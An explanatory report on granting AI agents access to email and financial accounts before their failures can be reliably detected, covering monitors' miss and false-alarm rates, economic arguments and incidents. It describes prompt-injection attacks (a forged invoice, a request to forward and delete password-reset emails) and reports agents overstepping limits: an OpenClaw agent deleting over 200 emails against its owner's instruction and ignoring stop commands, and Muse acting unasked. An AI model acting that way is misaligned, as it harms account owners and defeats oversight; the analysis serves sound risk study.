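# Should AI agents get broad access to personal and financial accounts before their failures can be reliably detected?

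## What agents with account access can do, and what the question asks

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human direction at each step. A chatbot answers questions and drafts text, and the user decides what to do with the answer. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, explains that a chatbot helps a user word a reply to a co-worker's message, while an agent can read the message, write the reply and send it without further help.

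Account access means the credentials or permissions that let an agent act in a person's or firm's email, files, payment services or databases. During 2026, large companies began offering the general public agents with this access. The agents make mistakes, and the automated systems that watch for those mistakes miss some of them. People therefore disagree about whether to grant agents broad access now or wait until someone can reliably notice and stop their failures.

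An agent's mistakes can do more harm when it has access to a person's accounts. Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change* compares two systems that help with a dinner reservation. A text-generating application that fails gives the customer a list with the wrong restaurants and dates, while an agent that fails books a table at the wrong restaurant. The same kind of mistake in health care or banking does far more damage.

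### How an agent works

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The model receives the user's request, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. It outputs either a message to the user or a structured request to use a tool, for example to search a mailbox for the word "invoice". Ordinary software around the model, usually called the harness, carries out that request, adds the result to the record and runs the model again with the updated record. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it. The model itself retains nothing about the user between sessions, so the harness stores notes and files, which make up the agent's memory, and feeds them back in later.

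Commercial agents run this loop on a rented computer. In Meta's version, which Sheasha (2026) describes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, each user gets a virtual machine in the cloud with a browser and storage, where the agent can write and run code, start subordinate agents and schedule jobs for later. It can also write its own connections to services that Meta has not set up in advance. Sheasha, an engineer and vice-president at Meta, writes that when the first staff to try the software gave it their inboxes and calendars and let it run unattended, this "didn't always work out as planned".

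Errors can build up over a long loop. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, as saying that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic" over twenty steps. If the steps are independent and the agent never repairs a mistake, the chance of completing all twenty without an error is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Real agents do repair some mistakes, and models have improved since Anadkat spoke in February 2026, so this figure illustrates how errors compound and does not measure any product.

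### How an agent gets into an account

The tidiest way to give an agent access to an account is delegated sign-in. For email, the user logs in on the provider's own page and approves a list of permissions that the agent's software has requested. The provider then issues a token, a string of characters that the software attaches to each later request. Every token has scopes, which define what its holder may do. One scope might cover reading mail and another sending it. The user can cancel the token later without changing the password. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, users who connect their email to Meta's agent choose whether it may only read mail or also send it. Permission only to look at data is called read access, while permission to change, send, spend or delete is called write access.

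Many websites offer no such tokens, so an agent signs in with its owner's saved password, which usually lets it do everything the owner can do there. OpenAI has moved towards this approach within eighteen months. The agent it introduced in July 2025 stopped and prompted the user to log in (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that OpenAI's current agents can, with the user's permission, fill in logins from ChatGPT's own password manager or from 1Password, a separate password manager.

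Programs mostly identify themselves to services with API keys, which are long secret strings, and log in to databases with usernames and passwords. Developers often keep these credentials in files or settings on the machines they work on. An agent that runs commands on such a machine can use them, including the credentials for a production database, the live database that a running service depends on.

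Some products let an agent use a password or payment card without seeing its details. Meta keeps passwords in separate storage on the user's virtual machine, and its payment partner Link generates a single-use card number so that the real card details stay hidden. This guards against theft of the password or card but does little to prevent misuse of the account, since an agent that cannot read the password to an email account can still send the wrong email from it.

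### One request, from email to transfer

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells an agent to pay the printer's invoice. The agent might go through these steps, with a chance to notice a failure at each:

1. The agent searches the mailbox and finds an invoice and a reminder. It may take the reminder for a second bill. An attacker may also have sent a forged invoice containing a prompt injection, which is text that an agent wrongly treats as instructions. Comparing the sender's address with earlier correspondence could expose the forgery.
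2. It extracts the payee, the account number, the amount and the due date. A comparison with the order, or with the last payment to the same printer, would show a misplaced decimal point or a new account number.
3. It signs in to the bank. A log of its actions now shows which account it opened, and a monitor can check that the task called for it.
4. It fills in the payment form. All the details are in one place and no money has moved, so stopping still costs almost nothing. An approval prompt, a request that a person confirm an action before the agent takes it, is most useful here, provided that the person reads it.
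5. It submits the payment. Some banks hold a transfer for a while; others settle it within seconds, and recovery then depends on the recipient or the bank.
6. It tells the owner that the invoice is paid. If the bank rejected the transfer, this report is itself a failure, and only the bank's record will reveal it.

TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) recounts a contrasting real case from OpenAI, in which an early tester's agent spotted an invoice the tester had forgotten to send, prepared it, and sent it after the tester approved.

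An agent's error may not become visible until long after it occurs. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examines 1,184 failed runs by coding agents that work through typed commands, and identifies the decisive error, the lock-in of the failure, and the first observable sign in each. The median gap between error and lock-in was one step, while signs typically appeared about ten steps after the error. Office errands are shorter and differ in kind, so these numbers may not apply to them, but the order of events can be the same. For example, an agent might misread an account number at step 2 and cause a loss at step 5, and the first sign may be a letter from the printer a month later.

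### What was on the market in December 2026

OpenAI announced its personal agents, Dots, on 29 September 2026. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and can also work on the user's laptop if the user allows it. At first individuals needed the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to the $20 Plus plan worldwide. Dots are on by default for large businesses on the Enterprise plan, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Depending on which accounts the user connects, a Dot can browse, send email and make purchases, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. In the United States a Dot can check out through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, if the user approves each purchase. Neither Keverenge nor Forlini gives the number of users.

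Meta launched Muse on 8 September for adults in the United States. Most of its functions are free. It works through its own app or WhatsApp, and it can connect to email, calendars, Instagram, Facebook and equipment in the home or car. Within weeks, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million were using it in some way, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in the company's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse. About 25% of them, or some 2.5 million people, used it on any given day.

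Zuckerberg said that shopping was the most common use, that more than a quarter of those people shopped through the agent, and that the average purchase exceeded $200. Plaid, which links apps to bank accounts, told Meta it had not seen comparable activity on any other service. Meta also had to ask Stripe, the payments company behind Link, to raise credit limits in the first week. Meta gave investors these figures about its own product, and setting up an agent is not the same as giving it broad access. Still, the figures show that spending through agents has gone well beyond a pilot.

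OpenClaw belongs to another class, the self-hosted agent, which runs on hardware its owner controls. Goldman describes users who run it day and night on a small desktop computer. The owner decides which credentials to leave on the machine and doesn't need a vendor's approval. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman that OpenClaw "shouldn't feel safe for most people". He had nonetheless used an agent to handle a dry-cleaning pickup. It negotiated with the cleaner by email, watched the doorbell camera to confirm the collection, and reported back.

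Workplace and coding agents reach other kinds of accounts. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code edit files and run commands with whatever credentials their environment holds. By February 2026, Aaron Levie, who runs the file-storage company Box, was calling it standard practice in modern engineering teams to give Claude Code a job by chat message. In April, OpenAI introduced shared agents for whole teams, built on Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as writing code and answering messages within permissions that the organisation sets. In July, OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a product for business agents that use company systems and take approved actions. The company argued that firms no longer need proof that agents can work and now need them to be reliable in production.

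### Failure, detection and the two error rates

A failure is an action, or a false report of one, that departs from what the account holder authorised or wanted, whether or not an attacker caused it. Researchers define failure differently. *ASCon* (2026), a paper on tracing failures in groups of agents, defines a failure for its detector as an action or intermediate result that conflicts with the user's task, the task's constraints, valid earlier information or the needs of the current step. Unfinished work, exploration and a later correction do not count as failures on their own. Excluding corrections makes sense when an agent rewrites a draft, but less sense when it has account access, because sending a second email does not retract the first.

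Engineers often use "failure" in a more mechanical sense. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists six common classes: tool errors, reasoning errors, invented facts or results, endless loops, a record so full that earlier context is lost, and refusals of valid requests. Software can detect several of these by counting, for example, how often an agent repeats a call without making progress. But a payment of the right amount to the wrong person might produce no technical error. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) covers such cases by sorting failures into four levels: technical components, operational loops, the agent's conduct, and the network and governance around it. The conduct level includes breaches of authorisation, honesty, privacy, safety, reversibility or oversight.

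Real-time failure detection is automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags failures, and halts the agent or alerts a person. It differs from a limit on access, such as a spending cap, which works even if nobody notices that anything has gone wrong. Srikumar argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* that relying on limits alone assumes designers can predict the failures, and that monitoring is meant to catch the unpredicted ones.

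A detector's miss rate is the share of failures it does not flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. Papers often report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. The best monitor in *Failure as a Process* had a real-time recall of 28.8%, so it missed about 71% of failures.

Judging a detector requires both its miss rate and its false-alarm rate, because failures are usually rare. In an invented case of 10,000 actions, ten of them failures, a detector with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would catch nine failures and flag about 100 harmless actions. Roughly eleven of every twelve alarms would be false, and a person who answers them may soon stop reading them. Making the detector less sensitive reduces the interruptions but raises the miss rate. Speed also matters, because a flag that arrives after a transfer has settled may count as a catch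 in a test even though the money has gone.

### Stakes, reversibility and affordances

In September 2025 the non-profit Partnership on AI published *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute as well as academic lawyers and computer scientists. The report proposed three factors for judging how much failure detection an agent needs. Stakes are how serious the consequences would be if the agent failed. Reversibility is how easily someone can correct or undo an action. Affordances are what the agent's design enables it to do.

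| Factor | Examples that call for more detection | Examples that call for less |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Access to sensitive personal and financial data; messages that can create legal liability; work in regulated high-risk fields; tasks that affect health or safety; changes to critical code or systems | Writing biographies, résumés or websites; scheduling; summarising |
| Reversibility | Financial transactions; deleting or overwriting data; sending communications | Actions through outside services that permit reversal under some conditions; work in a test environment |
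| Affordances | Free choice and chaining of tools; memory that lasts across sessions; extended reasoning and planning | Predefined tools and workflows; memory of a single episode |

The factors vary separately. Scheduling counts as low-stakes, but when an agent invites forty people to a meeting, it sends a message that nobody can call back. Deleting a production database is disastrous if there is no backup, but a good backup can reduce the harm to a few hours of inconvenience. An irreversible action is therefore best understood as one that nobody can undo without unreasonable expense or effort. Reading often avoids the reversibility problem, but an agent that can both read a mailbox and write to the open web can disclose what it has read.

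The affordances of Dots and Muse are near the demanding end by design, because these agents remember their users, choose among many tools and plan over days. The accounts the owner connects and the actions that wait for approval can still be adjusted. Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single control catches every kind of failure. Its examples are illustrative and do not include a maximum rate of missed failures for agents allowed to move money.

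### What "deployed" and "reliable" can mean

An agent's access can vary by task, and its release can be limited to some users. TechSpot reports that Dots do unsolicited background research with read-only tools, so the same product has read access for one job and write access for another. OpenAI released its workspace agents as a "research preview" only for business and education plans, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), for *Dots opens up*, that Dots went first to Pro subscribers because they need a lot of computing power and because a limited release would help the company learn how people use them. OpenAI widened the release after making Dots cheaper to run and, it told reporters, more reliable.

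An agent that works in a trial can still fail after release. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, ran an OpenClaw agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble before it deleted the contents of her real one. Debnath, an AI engineer, told the IEEE Computer Society that real requests are more complicated than those in demonstrations. Someone giving a demonstration asks for a meeting at 3 p.m., while a real user asks for one next week but not on Tuesday, and the agent has to deal with time zones and several people's calendars.

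"Reliable" is harder to define. Companies mostly apply the word to the agent, meaning that it finishes its tasks. OpenAI's own test, LifeVal, measures performance on jobs such as booking classes and ordering groceries. But an agent can finish its tasks and still exceed its authority. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which longer chains of delegation between agents led to more breaches of authorisation in some hierarchies, even as the agents completed more of the work.

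"Reliably" can also describe the detector. Someone may count detection as reliable because a monitor exists and has stopped some bad actions. A stricter reader will want a miss rate measured on realistic tasks, at a false-alarm rate that people can tolerate. According to RWATimes's (2026) summary of *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, standard tests should measure whether detectors catch failures, avoid needless interruptions, and respond promptly.

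Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still give opposite answers, because they have different agents in mind. One might say yes to an agent that reads a mailbox and drafts replies but waits for approval before sending them, while the other says no to an agent that pays bills overnight from a current account under a monitor with no published miss rate. They really disagree only if they are judging the same access, scale of release and standard of detection. The hardest case is giving the general public agents with write access to accounts where a mistake is serious and hard to undo, before anyone has shown how many failures the monitor misses.

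## The arguments for waiting and for deploying now

Many of the arguments for and against broad account access come from economics and computer security, and some predate AI agents by decades.

### Permanent losses and the value of waiting

The oldest argument for waiting is that some failures do permanent harm. People who lose money or a secret may never get it back. If they refuse access today, they can still grant it next year, when people will know more about how often agents fail and how well detectors work. On this argument, they should grant access only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm by a margin.

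Economists call this margin quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible decision. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse and there is a chance to learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for environmental damage and concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict the damaging activity to some extent. *Metis AI* (2026) applies their reasoning to tasks people delegate to AI. An ordinary expected-value calculation treats the decision as a single event, so it undervalues the chance to make a better decision later.

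Waiting can be worth more than granting access now, even when granting access now has a positive expected value. Suppose an agent would be worth $100 a month to its owner for a year, but there is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would cost the owner $1,500 in the first month and make the owner give the agent up. Suppose also that researchers will find the flaw within a month if it exists. Granting access today has an expected value of $940, because the owner has a 90% chance of gaining $1,200 and a 10% chance of ending up $1,400 worse off. Waiting a month has an expected value of $990, because the owner gets eleven good months, worth $1,100, if there is no flaw and loses nothing if there is one.

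*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) makes a similar argument about a whole economy. In their model, each sector can switch to a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous, and some that switch will be unable to switch back. Confidence in the technology grows as time passes without a disaster, so adoption should be slow at first and faster later. Faster technical progress eventually calls for more caution in this model, because the potential damage grows with the technology's abilities.

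Acemoglu and Lensman's argument is hard to apply to agents because it concerns adoption that nobody can reverse, and an owner can cancel an agent's access to a mailbox in a minute. Some of an agent's actions are permanent, such as sending a message or settling a transfer, so the argument supports withholding those actions more than withholding the agent. Waiting also helps only if information arrives in the meantime. If the researchers in the invented case could find the flaw only by watching people use the agent, they would not find it while everybody waited.

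### Harm to people who never agreed

An email account holds other people's secrets as well as its owner's. A friend who writes about an illness has chosen to tell the owner, and may never find out that an agent read the message. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, warn that an agent with access to phone conversations and social media could publish intimate details without the consent of the others involved. Because owners get the benefit while other people bear part of the harm, owners will grant access too readily, and their consent does not justify the risk to everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman find the same problem among firms, which adopt a risky technology too fast when they bear only part of the damage.

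Taken strictly, this argument would forbid many things people already accept, such as forwarding messages or letting secretaries and spam filters read their mail without asking each sender. Economists also have an alternative to delay, which is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a separate tax for each sector can bring adoption to the best pace. If regulators cannot set separate taxes, banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen may still help.

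Payment is a poor remedy for a leaked secret, though. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) point out that there is no defensible way to put a dollar value on an exposed customer record, and that nobody can call back a stolen dataset. They work for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but write in their own names. The objection from consent therefore has most force against an agent that can both read private mail and send information out, and much less where a mistake costs only money that somebody can refund.

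### One fault in many accounts

An agent that is safe enough for one person may be too dangerous for a whole country to adopt at once. If ten million people each hire a human assistant, their risks are mostly separate, but if their agents all run on the same model, they share some risks because one bad update or cleverly worded email may affect all of them. Banks, vendors and support staff who can handle a small, steady number of failures may be unable to handle a sudden large increase.

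Nagaraj and Lee set this out with a formula adapted from bank lending:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Severity depends on how large the harm is and how much of it someone can detect and repair. Blast radius is how far the agent's permissions let the harm spread. A lender can reduce its risk by making many unrelated loans, but using more agents doesn't reduce risk in this way when they share a model. The factors also tend to rise together, for example when an attack uses permissions that an agent had never used.

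*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which looks at agents as an insurer would, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80% and warns that a flaw at one of them could quickly affect every application that uses its models. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that agents from different firms may also settle on similar strategies without colluding, because they learned from overlapping data.

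Spreading accounts across several providers may not keep agents from failing together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weaker models from the same company. Nobody has established whether the same is true of agents that handle email and bills.

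Nagaraj and Lee prove that no amount of detection can make up for a lack of prevention when harm is irreversible, but their proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. An owner who reads an approval prompt before a transfer can stop the transfer. The result therefore doesn't settle the case for waiting, because it applies only to alarms that come too late. It does support blocking or holding dangerous actions, and it gives vendors a reason to release each new version to a small share of accounts first.

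### Risk and the loss of control

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because the risks grow as people give up control. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, chooses tools and their inputs, and decides whether to keep going. At the highest, it writes and runs new code. The researchers reviewed products and earlier literature against a list of values, and judged that risks to privacy, safety and security all grow with autonomy. An agent that can buy things from a bank account, for instance, could also drain it. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy.

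They noted in February 2025 that technology companies had held back agents that could make purchases on their own. Companies have since relaxed that restraint, as the shopping figures for Muse show. Muse also writes and runs code, the ability that marks the highest level, although Meta confines it to a virtual machine.

This argument is that risk rises with autonomy, and it includes no measured failure rates. The risk may still be worth taking at several of the levels. Mitchell and colleagues also find that some benefits, such as help for users and time saved, can grow with autonomy. They favour semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control, so their paper supports limiting an agent with account access more than banning it. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people averted disaster by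 checking other warning systems. This is a good reason to have a person check before a machine takes an irreversible action, but the people in that case had an independent source, while someone who approves a payment on a phone often has only the agent's own summary.

### People make mistakes too

Without an agent, a person pays the bills, and people mistype account numbers, miss deadlines and believe forged invoices. The fair comparison for a monitored agent is the person who would otherwise do the work. If the agent and its monitor together let through fewer harmful errors than that person would, withholding access causes harm. Mitchell and colleagues attribute a version of this view to supporters of full autonomy, who hope that AI can offset human error and irrationality. They also acknowledge that hunger, mood and lack of sleep do not make an agent inconsistent, although the underlying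 models are inconsistent in other ways.

The argument is sound but incomplete. It needs error rates for people and agents doing the same task, which would have to come from productivity studies. Even if the rates were equal, the risks might not be, because an agent can repeat a mistake hundreds of times overnight, while a tired bookkeeper makes one at a time and may notice it the next morning. An attack on agents may also spread further, since text that fools one agent may work on every copy of it, whereas a confidence trick that works on one bookkeeper may fail on the next.

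### Learning that requires real use

Supporters of early deployment also reply to the argument from irreversibility that some failures appear only when real people use agents with real accounts. Nobody can learn to detect these failures without seeing them, so waiting for good detectors could mean waiting indefinitely.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) gives the most careful version. Its model has two periods and a planner who does not know whether a technology is harmful. If it is, the chance that the harm shows up in the first period equals the rate of adoption, from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 per period, does damage of 4 per period if it is harmful, and has a 30% chance of being harmful. The first period then has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 =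 −0.2, so a planner who ignored learning would refuse. But a planner who adopts fully can stop if harm appears and continue if it does not, which gives the second period an expected value of 0.7. The total is +0.5 before any discount for delay, so the planner should adopt despite the expected loss in the first period.

Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, in which tests and the passage of time reveal harm even if no one adopts the technology. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best rate of adoption in the first period. In the table, an optimist is a planner who would have adopted the technology even without the prospect of learning.

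| How people learn about harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| Through tests and time | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

Granting account access is only partly reversible, since an owner can revoke the access but cannot always undo what the agent has done. Some evidence suggests that tests alone are not enough to show that failures can be reliably detected. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tests a monitor that reads an agent's conversations with simulated customers. The monitor separated failed runs from successful ones well when one AI model played the customer, but barely better than chance when another did. A detector that works well with simulated people may therefore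 work badly with real ones.

In Gans's model, however, the planner is a regulator who learns whether harm exists. A detector does not improve just because people use agents. Someone has to notice the failures, record them and use the records to improve the detector. Otherwise, more use leads to more failures, and people learn little from them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this kind of learning as an unsolved problem and suggests incident databases like aviation's.

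Learning from use does not require a general release either. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns both by expanding and by waiting, and that may care less about harm than society does. They show that a regulator who is unsure how the firm learns gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that changes as evidence comes in. They do not say where to set the cap. They are skeptical of blanket delay, and judge that a well-known 2023 letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight.

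In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the venture investor Tewari (2026) reaches a compatible answer for firms. Tewari compares full deployment, waiting and a pilot, and finds that a pilot beats waiting when what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. This assumes that the firm can abandon the pilot and lose only that cost. The assumption is easy to violate with agents, because a company that gives an agent on trial unrestricted access to its bank account can lose far more than it budgeted for the trial.

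### The price of delay and the pull of weaker tools

While people wait, they go without the benefits of agents. Breeanna Whitehead, who runs a consultancy on AI operations, told Goldman that agents are excellent at work that used to take a capable person two or three hours a day. The threat of restrictions can also discourage invention. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

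Whitehead's examples weaken the case for broad access, though. They include turning meeting notes into task lists, drafting follow-up emails and preparing research briefs. An agent can do all of this with read access and a folder for its drafts. Withholding write access therefore gives up only the extra value of letting the agent send, pay and delete without a person involved, which may be much smaller than the total benefit of broad access.

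Rapid progress can be a reason to wait or to deploy now. In Tewari's model, faster improvement can make it wiser to delay full deployment if a system that a firm installs today will benefit little from later progress. That condition may hold for a company that rebuilds its accounting around one model, but it hardly applies to a consumer whose agent improves whenever the vendor updates it.

A related argument is that if large companies withheld account access, some customers would run agents on their own computers instead. Those agents often have weaker safeguards, so total harm might rise. Demand for agents is strong. Greenstein, who had doubts about the safety of OpenClaw, told Goldman that meetups for its users showed people's "hunger" for useful AI. Fowler (2026) reports in *Agentic Email* having heard of "very senior and powerful people" who were letting agents handle their email despite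 the danger.

These reports show demand for risky tools, but not that people turn to them because safer ones are unavailable. Even if some people do, and the alternative does ten times as much harm per user, withholding the safer product increases total harm only if more than one in ten of its would-be users switch. Setting up a self-hosted agent takes some skill, so it is far from obvious that a tenth of Muse's users would do it.

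### When losses are small or reversible

Detecting failures matters less where a safeguard such as a spending cap or a backup already limits the harm. Yoav Shoham, co-founder of AI21 Labs, told Goldman that agents are fine for simple, low-stakes work with a high tolerance for error, such as reading 10,000 websites overnight. Partnership on AI notes that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it, which is another reason not to require the same monitoring everywhere.

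Fowler describes a design for an email agent that follows this logic. The agent can read messages but has no internet connection, and it writes its replies to a plain text file for a person to review. Fowler is concerned about a combination that the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": text from strangers, private information and a way to send things out. The design removes the last of these, but the agent can do much less as a result.

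People may misjudge what they have capped, which weakens this argument. A $50 limit on each payment still allows a $5,000 loss if the agent can make a hundred payments. Losses from email access are harder to cap because many services send password resets by email. Fowler repeats Willison's example of an attacker who asks the agent to forward the reset messages and then delete them. The loss could then extend to every account whose password can be reset through that mailbox.

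### A worked example

Most of these arguments turn on a few quantities, which a simple formula can bring together. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

If an agent takes 1,000 actions a month and 0.1% of them are harmful, it takes one harmful action a month on average. A detector that catches 90% of harmful actions in time to stop them, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, would miss an average of 0.1 harmful actions a month and raise about 20 false alarms.

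Let B be what the agent is worth to its owner each month, c the cost of dealing with a false alarm, and L the average loss from a missed failure. The net monthly value is:

V = B − N(1 − p)fc − Np(1 − d)L

If the agent is worth $100 a month and each false alarm costs $0.50 of the owner's time, the false alarms cost about $10 a month. That leaves $90 to cover 0.1 missed failures a month, so the agent is worth having, on average, only if a missed failure costs less than about $900.

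Now suppose that a missed failure would cost $20,000, perhaps the whole balance of a savings account. Setting V to zero and solving for d gives:

d = 1 − [B − N(1 − p)fc] / (NpL) = 1 − 90 / 20,000 = 99.55%

The detector must miss no more than about one failure in 220 without raising more false alarms. That is difficult because catching more failures generally means raising more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate reached 20%, the cost of false alarms alone would cancel out the agent's entire $100 of value.

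| Version of the example | Loss per missed failure at which the agent breaks even |
|---|---|
| No detector | $100 |
| Detector catches 90% and flags 2% of harmless actions | about $900 |
| Same detector, but the owner approves half of the alarms unread | about $170 |
| Detector catches 99% and flags 2% of harmless actions | about $9,000 |
| Detector catches 99% and flags 10% of harmless actions | about $5,000 |

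Limiting the loss can be much easier than improving the detector. If the bank lets the agent move no more than $500 a month, missed failures cost at most about $50 a month on average, and the original 90% detector leaves the owner $40 ahead. Without a detector, the same cap would leave the owner about $400 behind.

The formula also makes the argument from human error more exact. The agent and its detector let through one harmful action in every 10,000 actions. If the owner, doing the same work, would make harmful mistakes more often than that, and those mistakes were as serious as the agent's, the agent would be the safer choice.

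### Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

In the example, the detector raises about 21 alarms a month and only 0.9 of them are real, or about 4%. This happens even though the detector is right about 90% of harmful actions and 98% of harmless ones. There are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one, so a small error rate among the harmless actions produces many more alarms than a high success rate among the harmful ones. The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem:

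share of alarms that are real = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

Even a detector that caught every failure would raise the share of alarms that are real only to just under 5%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) worked this out for software that watches for computer break-ins. He imagined a small office whose machines write a million log records a day, about twenty of them from two break-ins. Even if the software caught every break-in and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that staff would stop caring when one went off. He mentions old security lore that the best time to get past an electronic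 alarm is during the day, when false alarms have made the staff lax.

The same arithmetic applies to current detectors for agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true alert when 2% of runs were under attack.

A detector can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. In the example, it narrows 1,000 actions to 21 that need checking. Checking them costs about $10 and prevents 0.9 failures, so it is worthwhile if a failure costs more than about $11. The danger is that the owner stops checking. When the owner approves half of the alarms unread, the break-even loss falls from about $900 to about $170, although the detector has not changed. Naagarajan and Streif suggest using a monitor to rank an agent's runs so that people review the most suspicious first. This suits work that can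 wait for review, but it does not help with a payment that has already gone out.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses an average loss, which can obscure a rare but very large one. Suppose that 99 missed failures in 100 cost $100 each and the other costs $80,100. The average is $900, so the agent breaks even by the formula, but few households could absorb the large loss. Missed failures also occur at irregular intervals. At an average of 0.1 a month, and if failures are independent, an owner has about a 70% chance of at least one within a year. A large company can spread such losses over many accounts and years, but a person with one savings account cannot, and may reasonably refuse a bet that is favourable on average.

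The formula also doesn't show whether failures happen together. If a million people use the agent, it predicts an average of 100,000 missed failures a month. If these are independent, the monthly total would hardly vary and an insurer could plan for it. But the same average could come from nine months with no failures and a tenth in which a shared fault strikes all million accounts. At $900 each, the losses in that month would be $900 million. The harmful share p can also change. Nagaraj and Lee stress that attackers adapt to the defences they meet, so last month's failure rate sets no limit on next month's.

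Finally, L covers only the owner's losses. Suppose a missed failure costs the owner $200 and the owner's correspondents $1,500, because the agent has sent them a fraudulent invoice from an address they recognize. The owner still gains a net $70 a month and so has reason to keep the agent. With the correspondents' losses included, the agent causes a net loss of $80 a month.

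## What incident reports show

Published incidents provide few of the inputs for the cost-benefit formula, because nobody knows how many tasks agents complete without trouble for each one that fails. They are more useful for showing which permissions an agent held, what it did with them, how someone discovered the failure, and how much of the damage that person could repair.

### Email and private messages

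Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent started working on her real inbox in February 2026, after behaving well on a test inbox. She had asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent was still technically able to delete mail, and it deleted more than 200 messages. Yue saw this and sent commands from her phone to stop it, but they had no effect, and she had to run to the Mac mini hosting the agent.

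Yue called this a "rookie mistake", as Goldman reports. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* relays her explanation that the larger inbox triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens the record of a session that has grown too long for the model. Yue believes that her instruction to wait was lost in the process, which would explain why the problem did not appear with the small test inbox. If Yue is right, the rule failed because it was only one piece of the text the model received. A read-only token would have prevented the deletions whatever the record contained. The agent later produced an apology and a promise that it would not happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, but an apology would not stop a later compaction from dropping another instruction.

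In a Reuters investigation, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things that Meta's own agent, Muse, had done unasked. Muse reminded one employee to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she wrote that she had "definitely" not given it access to other apps. A colleague then discovered that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones. Signal encrypts messages as they travel between phones, but a notification can display the text once a message arrives.

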